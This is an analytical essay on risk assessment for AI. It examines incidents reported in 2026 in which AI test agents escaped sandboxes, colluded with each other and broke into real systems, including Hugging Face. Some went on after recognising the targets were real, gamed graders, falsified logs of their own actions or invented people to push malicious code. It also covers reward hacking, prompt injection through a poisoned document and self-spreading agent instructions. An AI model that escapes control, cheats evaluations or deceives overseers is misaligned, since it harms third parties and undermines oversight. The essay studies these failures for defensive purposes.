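OpenAI first treated a model as having High cyber capability in February 2026. On 7 August, after a few days of tests on Astra, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold.

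The evidence came from several tests. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public benchmark of attacks on known flaws, but some of those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. AISI's December results support the Critical rating, according to ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial*.

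OpenAI acted when it could no longer rule out the dangerous level, and began the stricter controls more than three weeks before the final rating. This was the most useful part of the process, because tests give only lower bounds on capability and a company that waits for proof will usually act late.

Even so, the tests against the threshold detected the jump only after it had happened. OpenAI was already using Astra internally by then, and it doesn't say how long the model had had these abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accepts that safeguards have to cover every stage of training. A test before release protects the public from a new model but doesn't prevent harm the model could do during development.

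Thresholds also give little warning of the next jump. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* argues that developers compare today's demonstrated abilities with fixed milestones and have no adequate way to allow for a jump from a seemingly small advance. The levels are broad as well. A model that needs one human hint per attack might fall short of Critical because it doesn't work "without human intervention", yet be almost as useful as a Critical model to a criminal group that can supply the hint.

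A rating can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Jackson and colleagues argue that analysts should assess the whole system, including the model's tools and the software around it. If somebody builds better software around the model six months after release, the original assessment no longer describes what an attacker can use. Jackson and colleagues add that current risk models can't adjust their probabilities as such changes occur, so somebody has to notice the change and redo the estimate by hand.

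One company's threshold also doesn't bind its competitors. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimates that openly downloadable models are four to six months behind the best ones, ENTER.CO reports. Models comparable to Astra could therefore be openly downloadable during 2027. The centre advises organisations to redo their 2025 risk assessments.

The larger gap for the retailer is in which capabilities the thresholds cover. OpenAI describes its framework as tracking biological, chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. A model that writes much more convincing false claims about missing parcels could multiply the retailer's losses without reaching any of these thresholds. The retailer would have to detect that improvement itself, for instance by having each major new model write a few hundred false claims and measuring how many get past the retailer's agent, filter and reviewer.

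## Agents that exceed their task, and faulty test environments

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking anything, which CARMA's four examples of initiating events don't cover. Suppose the retailer's parcel records go offline, so its support agent can't confirm that a customer's return has arrived. The agent, which has been told to settle her claim, finds a supervisor's password in a shared folder, logs in and approves the refund itself. The customer may well be owed the money, and nobody has tricked or retrained the agent. The initiating event is a scope violation, an action outside an agent's authority that no attacker directed.

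According to its user, Replit's coding agent exceeded its task when it deleted his live database. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed much more serious cases. All three had been testing how well agents could hack, and all found faults in their test setups.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI runs these tests without some of the safeguards in its public products so that it can measure a model's full ability. It relies instead on a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. In July 2026, agents got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's August technical report traces the events back to May.

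| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other messages on an internal server during training, and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Found the takeover, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
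| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again and found exposed Hugging Face login credentials | Hadn't yet detected the escape |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's live systems | Hadn't yet detected the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert, found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories and read some internal data. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrator access across several clusters of machines.

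Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, two days after the break-in began. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the agents to the breach on 20 July, nine days after it began. The alert that started its investigation came from the agents' separate attack on OpenAI itself. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its part in the breach.

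Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. For a risk analyst, missing a warning and not acting on one are different failures. The alarm on 27 June worked, but the people who received it let the test go on. Suppose an alarm detects 90 per cent of escapes, and staff stop the test after half of the alarms. The alarm and staff together then stop 45 per cent of escapes (0.9 × 0.5). An analyst who entered only the detection rate in an event tree would estimate double that share.

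After a serious alert, OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This addresses what went wrong in June. The company also says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, and an earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

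### What the agents were after

Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for at least four hours joined in.

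Most of the trouble began with tasks that couldn't be done. Of the 898 tasks, there are 198 (22 per cent) that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests. They made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents couldn't solve them honestly, so they looked for a way to fool the program that marked their work. They had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the program would check how they had obtained each answer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marking worked, and less to steal answers.

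OpenAI hadn't included any such check. The agents broke into another company's systems to help them defeat a safeguard that didn't exist.

OpenAI's account puts more emphasis on agents searching for solutions online. This difference affects the remedy, because storing the answers more securely would do little to stop agents that wanted to learn about the marking. The motives also overlapped. Greenblatt's summary of the inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), lists learning about the marking as the most common reason but also mentions agents that wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared credentials.

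In August METR read the agents' reasoning, which shows that they discussed cheating openly and recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Fortune (2026) had suggested in late July that the models may not have considered their actions cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents may still have had no wish to damage anything, but knowing this is of little use to a risk analyst, because the retailer loses as much when its agent misuses a supervisor's password to help a customer as when a thief uses it.

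### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own tests. Anthropic found six in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into real systems. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes breaches of three organisations, the earliest in April.

Claude's task in each case was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment. Neither company knew about the access until Anthropic's review.

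| Model | What happened | How the model responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, four runs | Attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional company's name; took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Mythos 5, one run | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems; used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into its systems | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided it was still in a simulation |
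| Internal research model, one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic began the review and stopped its cyber tests on 23 July, and identified all three incidents the next day. The earliest had therefore gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions either. The barrier that worked soonest was at the public registry, which automatically removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour.

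Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. That is a fair description of how Claude got onto the internet, but it explains less of what happened next, since Opus 4.7 continued in all four runs after recognising that the company was real. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then found reasons to dismiss the concern. Anthropic accepts that, whatever Mythos 5 believed, the lengths it went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

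The newest of the three models behaved best, which Anthropic finds cautiously encouraging. But each model faced a different situation, and the newest stopped only after breaking in.

Cases at Meta and Google involved Irregular, the same testing partner as in Anthropic's incidents. Developers who use the same supplier can share a weakness without knowing it, so an analyst should check who runs each developer's tests before counting them as separate safeguards. The shared partner doesn't by itself establish that Irregular was at fault, and Anthropic accepts a share of the responsibility for its own incidents.

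### Files on a Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the agent opened the files.

Detection took between six and eleven weeks, and notification took at least another ten days. An analyst should estimate the two delays separately, because better monitoring shortens only the first. The second matters to anyone whose records were in the files, since the government can't warn people or close the gap until it is notified. The dates don't establish whether the agent got past a control or found files left open. If the files were open, the portal needs repair as well as the agent.

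### Ten runs in 122

AISI's *Incident Report* describes its own case, in which it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI found the problem on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, but some agents had been acting outside their task since 25 July.

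In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found that no harm resulted, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were careful.

These are the closest thing to a published rate of scope violations. At least one violation occurred in 8 per cent of all runs, but the rate varied widely between models.

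| Model | Runs | Runs with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The zero is weak evidence about any one of the five other models, which had about nine runs each on average. If runs were independent, a model that exceeded its task in a quarter of them would have about a 7.5 per cent chance of never doing so in nine runs (0.75⁹).

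The runs weren't fully independent. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The ten runs with violations are therefore weaker evidence than ten separate decisions would be.

The 8 per cent rate also can't be applied to ordinary use because of the test conditions. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the agents hadn't been told what they were prohibited from doing online. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. A company whose agents have narrower access and clearer instructions should expect a lower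 rate, but these results can't show how much lower.

Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 look far more reassuring, at about one in 23,500. The two figures measure different things. The expected number of violations in a series of runs is:

violations = runs × P(a way out exists) × P(the agent misuses it, given that it exists)

AISI gave every agent a way out, so its 8 per cent estimates the last term under its own test conditions. Anthropic's figure combines the last two terms, and Anthropic doesn't report how many runs had the faulty connection. The share of agents that broke into a real system when they could would be about 4 per cent if one run in 1,000 had the faulty connection, and about 43 per cent if one in 10,000 did.

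The retailer can estimate the two terms separately. It might find from its maintenance logs that the parcel records are offline for five days a year, affecting 1,500 chats. It could then switch off the records in a copy of its system, connected to a dummy payment system, and count how often the agent exceeds its authority to work around the outage. If the agent does so in one chat in 500, the retailer should expect three violations a year.

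### What started each sequence

Leveson's objection that the choice of a first event is arbitrary applies to all these cases, since each involves a faulty set-up, an agent's decision and the agent's training, and any of these could be called the first event. The NRC's test is whether a safeguard has to respond to the event, and it gives different results for OpenAI and Anthropic.

At OpenAI, the initiating event was an agent's first attempt to get out of the sandbox. The network controls, the alarms and the staff who responded to them were there to deal with such an attempt. The impossible tasks explain why attempts were common, but the agents made their own way out by exploiting flaws that nobody had known about.

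At Anthropic, the initiating event was the start of a test with an open connection. Claude's instructions were to attack a target, so an attack was within its task as long as the target was simulated. Since the connection did not contain Claude, the next barrier was its own judgement. That judgement did not stop Claude in five of the six runs, and in the sixth it stopped Claude only after the break-in.

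AISI had opened the connection on purpose, so the initiating event there was an agent's first action against a real person or organisation. The faulty prompts probably made this more likely, but some agents did the same when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly.

OpenAI reviewed the training of the model that did most of the attacking, an internal research model that it never intended to release, and found that the model had been rewarded for finishing tasks in unintended ways. In one case, an agent was asked to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. In one of the training runs that OpenAI examined, agents probed the systems around them more often as training went on.

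By the NRC's test, the training is one reason attempts were frequent, not an initiating event. The training also gave every copy of the model the same habits, so 700 agents joining an attack is closer to one common-cause failure than to 700 separate events.

Each choice of starting point leads to a different remedy:

| Where the analysis starts | Remedy | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty set-up | Before a test, check that connections are closed, tasks can be solved and instructions state the limits | Agents that find a way through a closed connection |
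| The agent's decision | Watch agents as they work, and stop them when in doubt | Harm done before anybody reacts |
| The training | Stop rewarding shortcuts, and look for bad habits before using the model | Models already in use, and shortcuts that the graders miss |

Checking the connection would have taken little effort and prevented all three of Anthropic's breaches. It wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI, where the connection was supposed to be closed but the agents got through anyway. OpenAI is adding independent layers of isolation, and says sandboxes for its high-risk work should hold even if one layer fails. AISI is restricting internet access and will check that tasks can be solved in the intended way.

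Clearer instructions may also help a lot. After the incident, OpenAI repeated its hacking tests with the software and standing instructions from its public products, which encourage agents to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, this reduced the agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if the same reduction applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain. Even a few could matter, because a single agent had set up the message board that the others used.

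Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, tested 23 models in 11 environments and measured how 12 features of the environment affected unsanctioned behaviour. The six strategic features and the six non-strategic ones contributed about equally. A company that considers only what an agent stands to gain by breaking the rules may therefore overlook about half of what makes violations more likely.

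Removing shortcuts from training is harder because an agent that finds a quicker way to finish a job is usually doing what its user wants. OpenAI acknowledges that the boundary between wanted and unwanted shortcuts is difficult to draw. The retailer can draw part of it by giving its agent an acceptable way to fail. If the parcel records are offline, the agent could tell the customer that it can't settle her claim today and pass the case to a person. The retailer could score that as a correct result.

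### Who gets to look

It is hard to believe that the largest incident was a stunt to show off powerful models, though Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were staged for that purpose. Hugging Face reported the largest one to law enforcement before anybody connected it with OpenAI, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from its own side.

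Outsiders know much less about the training. METR's inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, dates that OpenAI chose, and did not examine how the behaviour arose or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version, although METR says that any important removals are noted in the report. The claim that training reinforced the behaviour therefore rests on OpenAI's own review. It is believable, partly because it reflects badly on the company, but nobody independent has confirmed it.

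METR also had far more material than three people could read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. The investigators noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had experimented with falsifying the record of their own actions, which made those transcripts unreliable. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to find.

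METR has called for independent investigators to examine root causes as well. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Anthropic was discussing a review of its three incidents with METR, and AISI intends to have METR review its own. Using one investigator makes the cases easier to compare, but any blind spot in METR's methods would affect all three inquiries.

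## How effects spread beyond the first failure

The retailer's event trees end when it pays a wrongful refund, but harm can go on spreading after an event like that, sometimes to people who never dealt with the agent. PRA for AI divides the results of an initiating event into three types:

- Direct results come from the event itself. One of CARMA's examples is a deepfake campaign.
- Indirect results come from a series of related events, such as a gradual loss of trust.
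- Cascading results involve further failures. If a circuit breaker fails during a short circuit, a small fault can shut down much of a power grid.

Suppose the retailer's agent gives a woman's address to her violent former partner, and newspapers report it. The direct result is the danger to her. Indirectly, other customers stop giving the retailer their real addresses, and some of their parcels go missing. There is also a cascading result, because a second safeguard fails. The story prompts so many complaints that the evening reviewer has time to check only a fifth of the day's refunds, and some wrongful ones go through unread.

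The direct and indirect results increase the harm from the address leak, while the cascading result makes a different scenario, involving refunds, more likely. The reviewer's miss rate rises from 30 to 86 per cent, as it does on a busy sale day. An analyst who assessed leaks and refunds separately would have no reason to connect them.

### A poisoned document, step by step

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* divides a risk pathway, its term for the route from a system to a harm, into six elements. In its example, an attacker plants a document among the company files that a system searches before answering questions, and private data leaks.

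| Element | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Source aspect | A capability, area of knowledge or affordance that could start a pathway | The system takes in outside documents by itself |
| Source aspect-adjacent hazard | A danger that follows closely from the source aspect | An attacker could supply a document with hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | A state the risk passes through | The system processes the document and stores it with the other files |
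| Propagation operator | A mechanism that carries or changes the risk between steps | A routine question makes the system retrieve the document and follow the instructions |
| Terminal aspect-adjacent hazard | The last vulnerability before the harm | The system forwards sensitive data to an outsider |
| Terminal aspect | The area of life that suffers | Individuals' privacy and security |

The initiating event isn't one of the six elements. Here it would be the attacker supplying the document.

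One planted document can cause more than one leak. Suppose that staff ask the system 1,000 questions a week, that one question in 500 makes it retrieve the document, and that it follows the document's instructions in 2 per cent of those cases. The expected number of leaks is then 0.04 a week (1,000 × 0.002 × 0.02), or about two a year. If somebody deletes the document after a month, the expected total is about 0.17.

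An analyst could easily underestimate the number of leaks by drawing an event tree with a single branch for whether the system obeys. That tree would give 0.02 leaks per planted document, about a hundredth of the right figure for a document that stays in the files for a year. It would also leave out the benefit of searching the files regularly, because it doesn't account for how long the document stays there.

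### Names for the ways a risk spreads

CARMA uses the term "propagation operators" for the ways a risk can spread, grow or change between two steps. Its framework lists 26 of them in seven groups. Assessors can apply them to a pathway they already know to think of variants, for instance by supposing that many hospitals adopt the same faulty model.

CARMA links several operators in an example about medical diagnosis. A system makes slightly worse diagnoses for one group of patients ("skew"). The harm builds up as more patients use the system ("accrual") and spreads as other health providers adopt similar models ("correlation"). Doctors then adapt their practice until they rely on the system ("entrainment"), and the group's health suffers.

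CARMA's operators are descriptions with no measured strength, although the word "operator" suggests a mathematical function that turns one risk into a larger one. Some describe how a sequence starts ("malfunction" and "targeted misuse") or ends ("economic effect") rather than how effects spread.

CARMA allows assessors to estimate an operator's effect from data, a validated model or structured expert judgement, or to describe it only in words. It expects them to usually use judgement for steps that pass through society. An assessor who writes "entrainment" between two steps has therefore recorded that the risk may grow, but not by how much. The list of operators is still useful as a prompt if the assessor then works out what would need to be measured.

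### Small harms and small chances

CARMA uses "accrual" in two ways. In the diagnosis example, it means small harms that add up to a large one. The list of operators calls this "accumulation" and uses "accrual" for an event that is unlikely in any one month but likely over several years. The two meanings need different calculations. For small harms, the analyst multiplies the number of cases by the harm in each. For a rare event, the analyst uses the formula for repeated jailbreak attempts, with months in place of attempts.

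Suppose the retailer's agent rounds every refund down by an average of 20p. Over 500,000 refunds a year, customers lose £100,000 in total, and probably none of them complains. Somebody has to add up the shortfall across all customers to find this fault.

Suppose that each month there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the agent leaks an address and someone dies as a result. An analyst who looks only at the next month might ignore this risk, but over ten years the chance of at least one such death is about 11 per cent (1 − 0.999¹²⁰).

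The invented references that Yin counted in scientific papers are a real case of small harms adding up. Each one probably does little damage. The count doesn't measure how much they harm later research, which is what a risk analyst would want to know.

### Many organisations, one model

There is stronger evidence for correlation, in which many organisations fail in the same way because they rely on the same system. This resembles the common-cause failure of the retailer's filter and reviewer, except that the parts that fail together belong to different organisations.

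Suppose 100 retailers each have a 1 per cent chance a year of a fault that stops all refunds for a week. On average, there will be one stoppage a year. If the faults are independent, they usually affect one retailer at a time, and its customers can shop elsewhere. If all 100 retailers use the same model and it fails everywhere for the same reason, they all stop refunds in the same week about once a century. Each retailer would calculate the same 1 per cent risk in both cases, so its own risk assessment can't distinguish between them.

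Sharing a model can cause harm even when nothing fails. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that decision-makers can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for any one of them alone.

In a hypothetical case, two employers take turns hiring from three applicants, only one of whom is good. A screening algorithm ranks her first 70 per cent of the time and last 30 per cent of the time. If both employers use it, one of them hires her 70 per cent of the time. Without the algorithm, each employer would recognise her only 65 per cent of the time, but the second would get an independent chance whenever the first missed her, so one of them would hire her about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.35²).

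The difference is so large because this algorithm ranks her last whenever it doesn't rank her first. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the effect is possible under very general assumptions, but an analyst would need data on real employers to know how often it happens.

Applicants whom every employer rejects may lose the most. If five employers each independently reject 20 per cent of qualified applicants, all five will reject about 3 applicants in 10,000 (0.2⁵). If the employers all follow the same model, all five will reject 2,000 in 10,000.

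In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) used standard fairness datasets to test how much shared components make outcomes more alike. Sharing training data reliably had this effect, which was generally larger for individuals than for groups. An audit that compares rejection rates for men and women could therefore miss the people whom every employer rejects.

The results were mixed when systems shared a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, and the method of adaptation made a significant difference. An analyst therefore needs to know more than that two companies bought the same model to work out how strongly their failures correlate. Companies that use different models may also fail together, since Kim and colleagues found that models from separate developers often choose the same wrong answers.

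Shared models also have some advantages. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes Peng and Garg's finding that, in markets that match applicants with places, a shared evaluation can help applicants identify places that would accept them, though it makes outcomes more variable for high-risk individuals. The paper also reviews work suggesting that a company may be able to choose a different model from its competitors without losing accuracy, because many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about particular people.

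Correlation is therefore one of the few operators whose strength an analyst could measure directly. For example, a regulator could send the same 1,000 test applications to every large employer's system and count the qualified applicants that all the systems reject.

### When the old way of working disappears

CARMA's definition of entrainment covers addiction and social pressure as well as economic dependence. A company risks adapting its way of working to a system until it can no longer switch the system off.

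*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways that reliance on AI could reinforce itself. When firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they stop investing in the human skills for it, which makes the handover to AI more likely and more necessary. And as more people use AI in their work and social lives, those who don't are at a greater disadvantage. Both mechanisms are plausible, but the paper argues for them without measuring either.

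Entrainment causes harm by weakening a barrier. Suppose a fault in the retailer's agent costs customers £3,000 a day. In the agent's first year, the retailer can switch it off and have its clerks take over the next morning, so the fault costs £3,000. Five years later the clerks have left, and hiring and training replacements takes a month. If the retailer keeps the agent running in the meantime, the same fault costs about £90,000.

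The retailer could measure how dependent it has become on the agent by switching it off for one day a year and recording how many refunds its staff process. If the number falls every year, the event trees should include a longer delay before the retailer can stop a fault.

### Harm that repeats without people

Another CARMA example, which mentions "automated exploitation", begins with careless developers using AI to write code. Self-replicating scripts then exploit further weaknesses, until many important systems have the same security problem. The framework's list of operators doesn't include "automated exploitation", and CARMA gives no figure for how fast such scripts might spread.

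Epidemiologists have a measure that would fit. *R* is the average number of further systems that each affected system goes on to affect before somebody stops it:

R = attempts by each affected system × chance that an attempt succeeds

If *R* is below 1, the spread dies out, and the expected total, including the first system, is 1 / (1 − R).

| R | Expected number of affected systems |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
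| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 1 or more | No fixed limit until the harm runs short of new systems |

The same formula applies to agents that pass harmful instructions to each other. Suppose the retailer's agent exchanges messages with suppliers' agents, and a fraudster plants an instruction that includes a command to pass it on. Each agent that obeys contacts 40 others a day, and 2 per cent of those obey. If somebody isolates each affected agent after a day, *R* is 0.8 and the instruction affects five agents on average. If isolation takes two days, *R* is 1.6 and the instruction could reach most of the network.

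A retailer that tested only its own agent would find that it obeys such messages 2 per cent of the time in both cases. Whether the instruction spreads widely depends just as much on how many others each agent contacts and how quickly the agents' owners respond.

Real cases suggest that agents can influence each other strongly, but we can't get a value for *R* from these cases. In the Hugging Face break-in, most of the agents that had spent hours on the shared message board joined the attack. This suggests influence, but the agents also had the same training and many of the same impossible tasks, and those most inclined to cheat may have stayed on the board longest. To separate influence from these other explanations, OpenAI would have to run the same agents on the same tasks with and without the board and compare how many attacked.

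Behaviour can also pass between models through their training data. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody, defensive or hostile. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting can now easily produce similar behaviour in unrelated models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They accept that Sydney did little actual harm. The spread also depended on people at several points, and a model that behaves like Sydney when prompted may simply be imitating a famous character. The case is therefore evidence that this route exists, but not a measure of how dangerous it is.

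### Harm without a starting event

All of these mechanisms spread a failure that has already begun, and a PRA analyst would look for the event that started it. Two accounts of AI catastrophe challenge this approach because, in both, most of the harm builds up without any single event that explains it.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, is concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity can't recover. Most writers on the subject imagine a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system suddenly causes disaster. Kasirzadeh proposes an "accumulative" alternative, which depends on four premises:

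1. Many different AI systems cause limited harms, such as manipulation, security breaches, intrusive surveillance, lost jobs and violations of rights.
2. These harms spread through connected economic, political and military systems and make each other worse.
3. As the harms build up, society becomes less able to recover from the next one.
4. Once society is weak enough, a further shock causes a collapse that nobody can reverse.

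She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. A cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Financial markets, which AI has already made unstable, crash. Years of fabricated news have left people too distrustful to cooperate. Governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

An analyst could start an event tree with the cyberattack that triggers the collapse in this story, but whether the attack causes collapse depends on conditions that had built up over decades. Suppose an attack has a 1 in 10 chance of causing collapse in the weakened society and a 1 in 1,000 chance in a healthy one. Halving the number of attacks would halve the risk, while restoring society's health would cut it by 99 per cent. An analyst who started with the attack and treated the 1 in 10 chance as fixed would overlook restoring society's health, even though it reduces the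 risk more.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more closely connected, and that COVID-19 quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence for her second premise but not for her fourth, because most economies recovered within a few years.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh sees the complexity as a strength of her account, because it leads people to monitor the connections between harms. I think this shows that monitoring would be valuable, but not that it would work. She acknowledges that researchers still need to build and test the models, find reliable warning signs, and decide where the critical thresholds lie.

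Kulveit and colleagues go further, because their account doesn't need a final shock. It also doesn't need a sudden jump in capability or any AI system that seeks power. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve human interests, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
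3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so a loss of influence over one makes it harder to keep influence over the rest.
6. If people lose influence over all of them, they could become permanently unable to command resources, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

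Kulveit and colleagues support the second claim with the example of states that live on oil revenue, which need less tax from their citizens and can become less answerable to them. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive a change in the state's source of revenue. But oil never replaced a country's officials, police and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI could.

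The argument depends mostly on the third claim. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, through many waves of automation, which gives sceptics reason to expect this to continue. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complex ones, while AI may compete with people in nearly all mental work. The two sides disagree about whether there will still be enough well-paid work that people do better or more cheaply than AI. The historical record can't settle this, because no earlier machine was a general substitute for human thought.

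The fifth claim is a response to people who expect society to notice the problem and correct it. A government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income, but this economic remedy would weaken citizens' political position, because they would depend on the state for income while the state no longer needed their taxes. Companies that profit from AI would also use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

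Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts include only feedback that makes the risks worse and leave out opposition and conflict that could slow or reverse the process. In his view, they treat technology as if it developed by itself, when people decide what to invent and whether to use it.

The objection is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, redistribution and cultural resistance, and give reasons why each might fail. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance, although their resistance leads to more of it. But neither account estimates how often these remedies would fail, or measures whether the forces that push people out of these systems are stronger than those that bring them back in. The conclusion depends on which forces are stronger.

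Jedlička also expects change to be much less gradual. People act on what they believe is coming, so a bank can fail because its customers think it will. The expectation of very powerful AI could likewise cause a political upheaval before one exists. If he is right, analysts will have sudden events to study, but those events may start with what people expect of AI rather than with anything an AI system does.

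### Tracking levels and thresholds

An analyst can still do something useful when there is no single event to count. The method is to choose a quantity that matters, measure it regularly, and decide in advance what level requires action. For a quantity that is falling, the warning level is:

warning level = lowest safe level + (fall per month × months needed to respond)

The retailer could apply this to its dependence on the agent by measuring what share of a normal day's refunds its staff could process alone. Suppose it needs a share of at least 25 per cent to cope with an outage, the share is falling by 5 percentage points a month, and hiring and training take four months. It should start hiring when the share reaches 45 per cent (25 + 5 × 4). If it waits until 25 per cent, the share will have fallen to 5 per cent by the time the new staff are ready.

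The decline has no obvious beginning, but the share reaches 45 per cent on a specific date, and somebody has to respond when it does. Reaching 45 per cent therefore comes close to the NRC's definition of an initiating event, and the analyst can draw a tree with branches for whether managers notice the warning and whether they act on it.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several quantities to measure across whole societies. Economists could track AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how many major corporate decisions they make. Researchers could also track how much of the most popular culture is produced by AI, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI systems become.

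Some obvious measures, such as wages, could mislead governments. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. A government that watched only wages would see them rise until shortly before the collapse, so it would also need to track how many tasks people still do.

Kasirzadeh proposes that separate bodies each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Together they could notice several sectors weakening at once, which no single body would see. They would still need warning thresholds, which no one has established, and these would have to be set early because governments respond slowly. If a measure worsens by 4 points a year and a new law takes three years to pass and enforce, the warning has to come 12 points before the limit.

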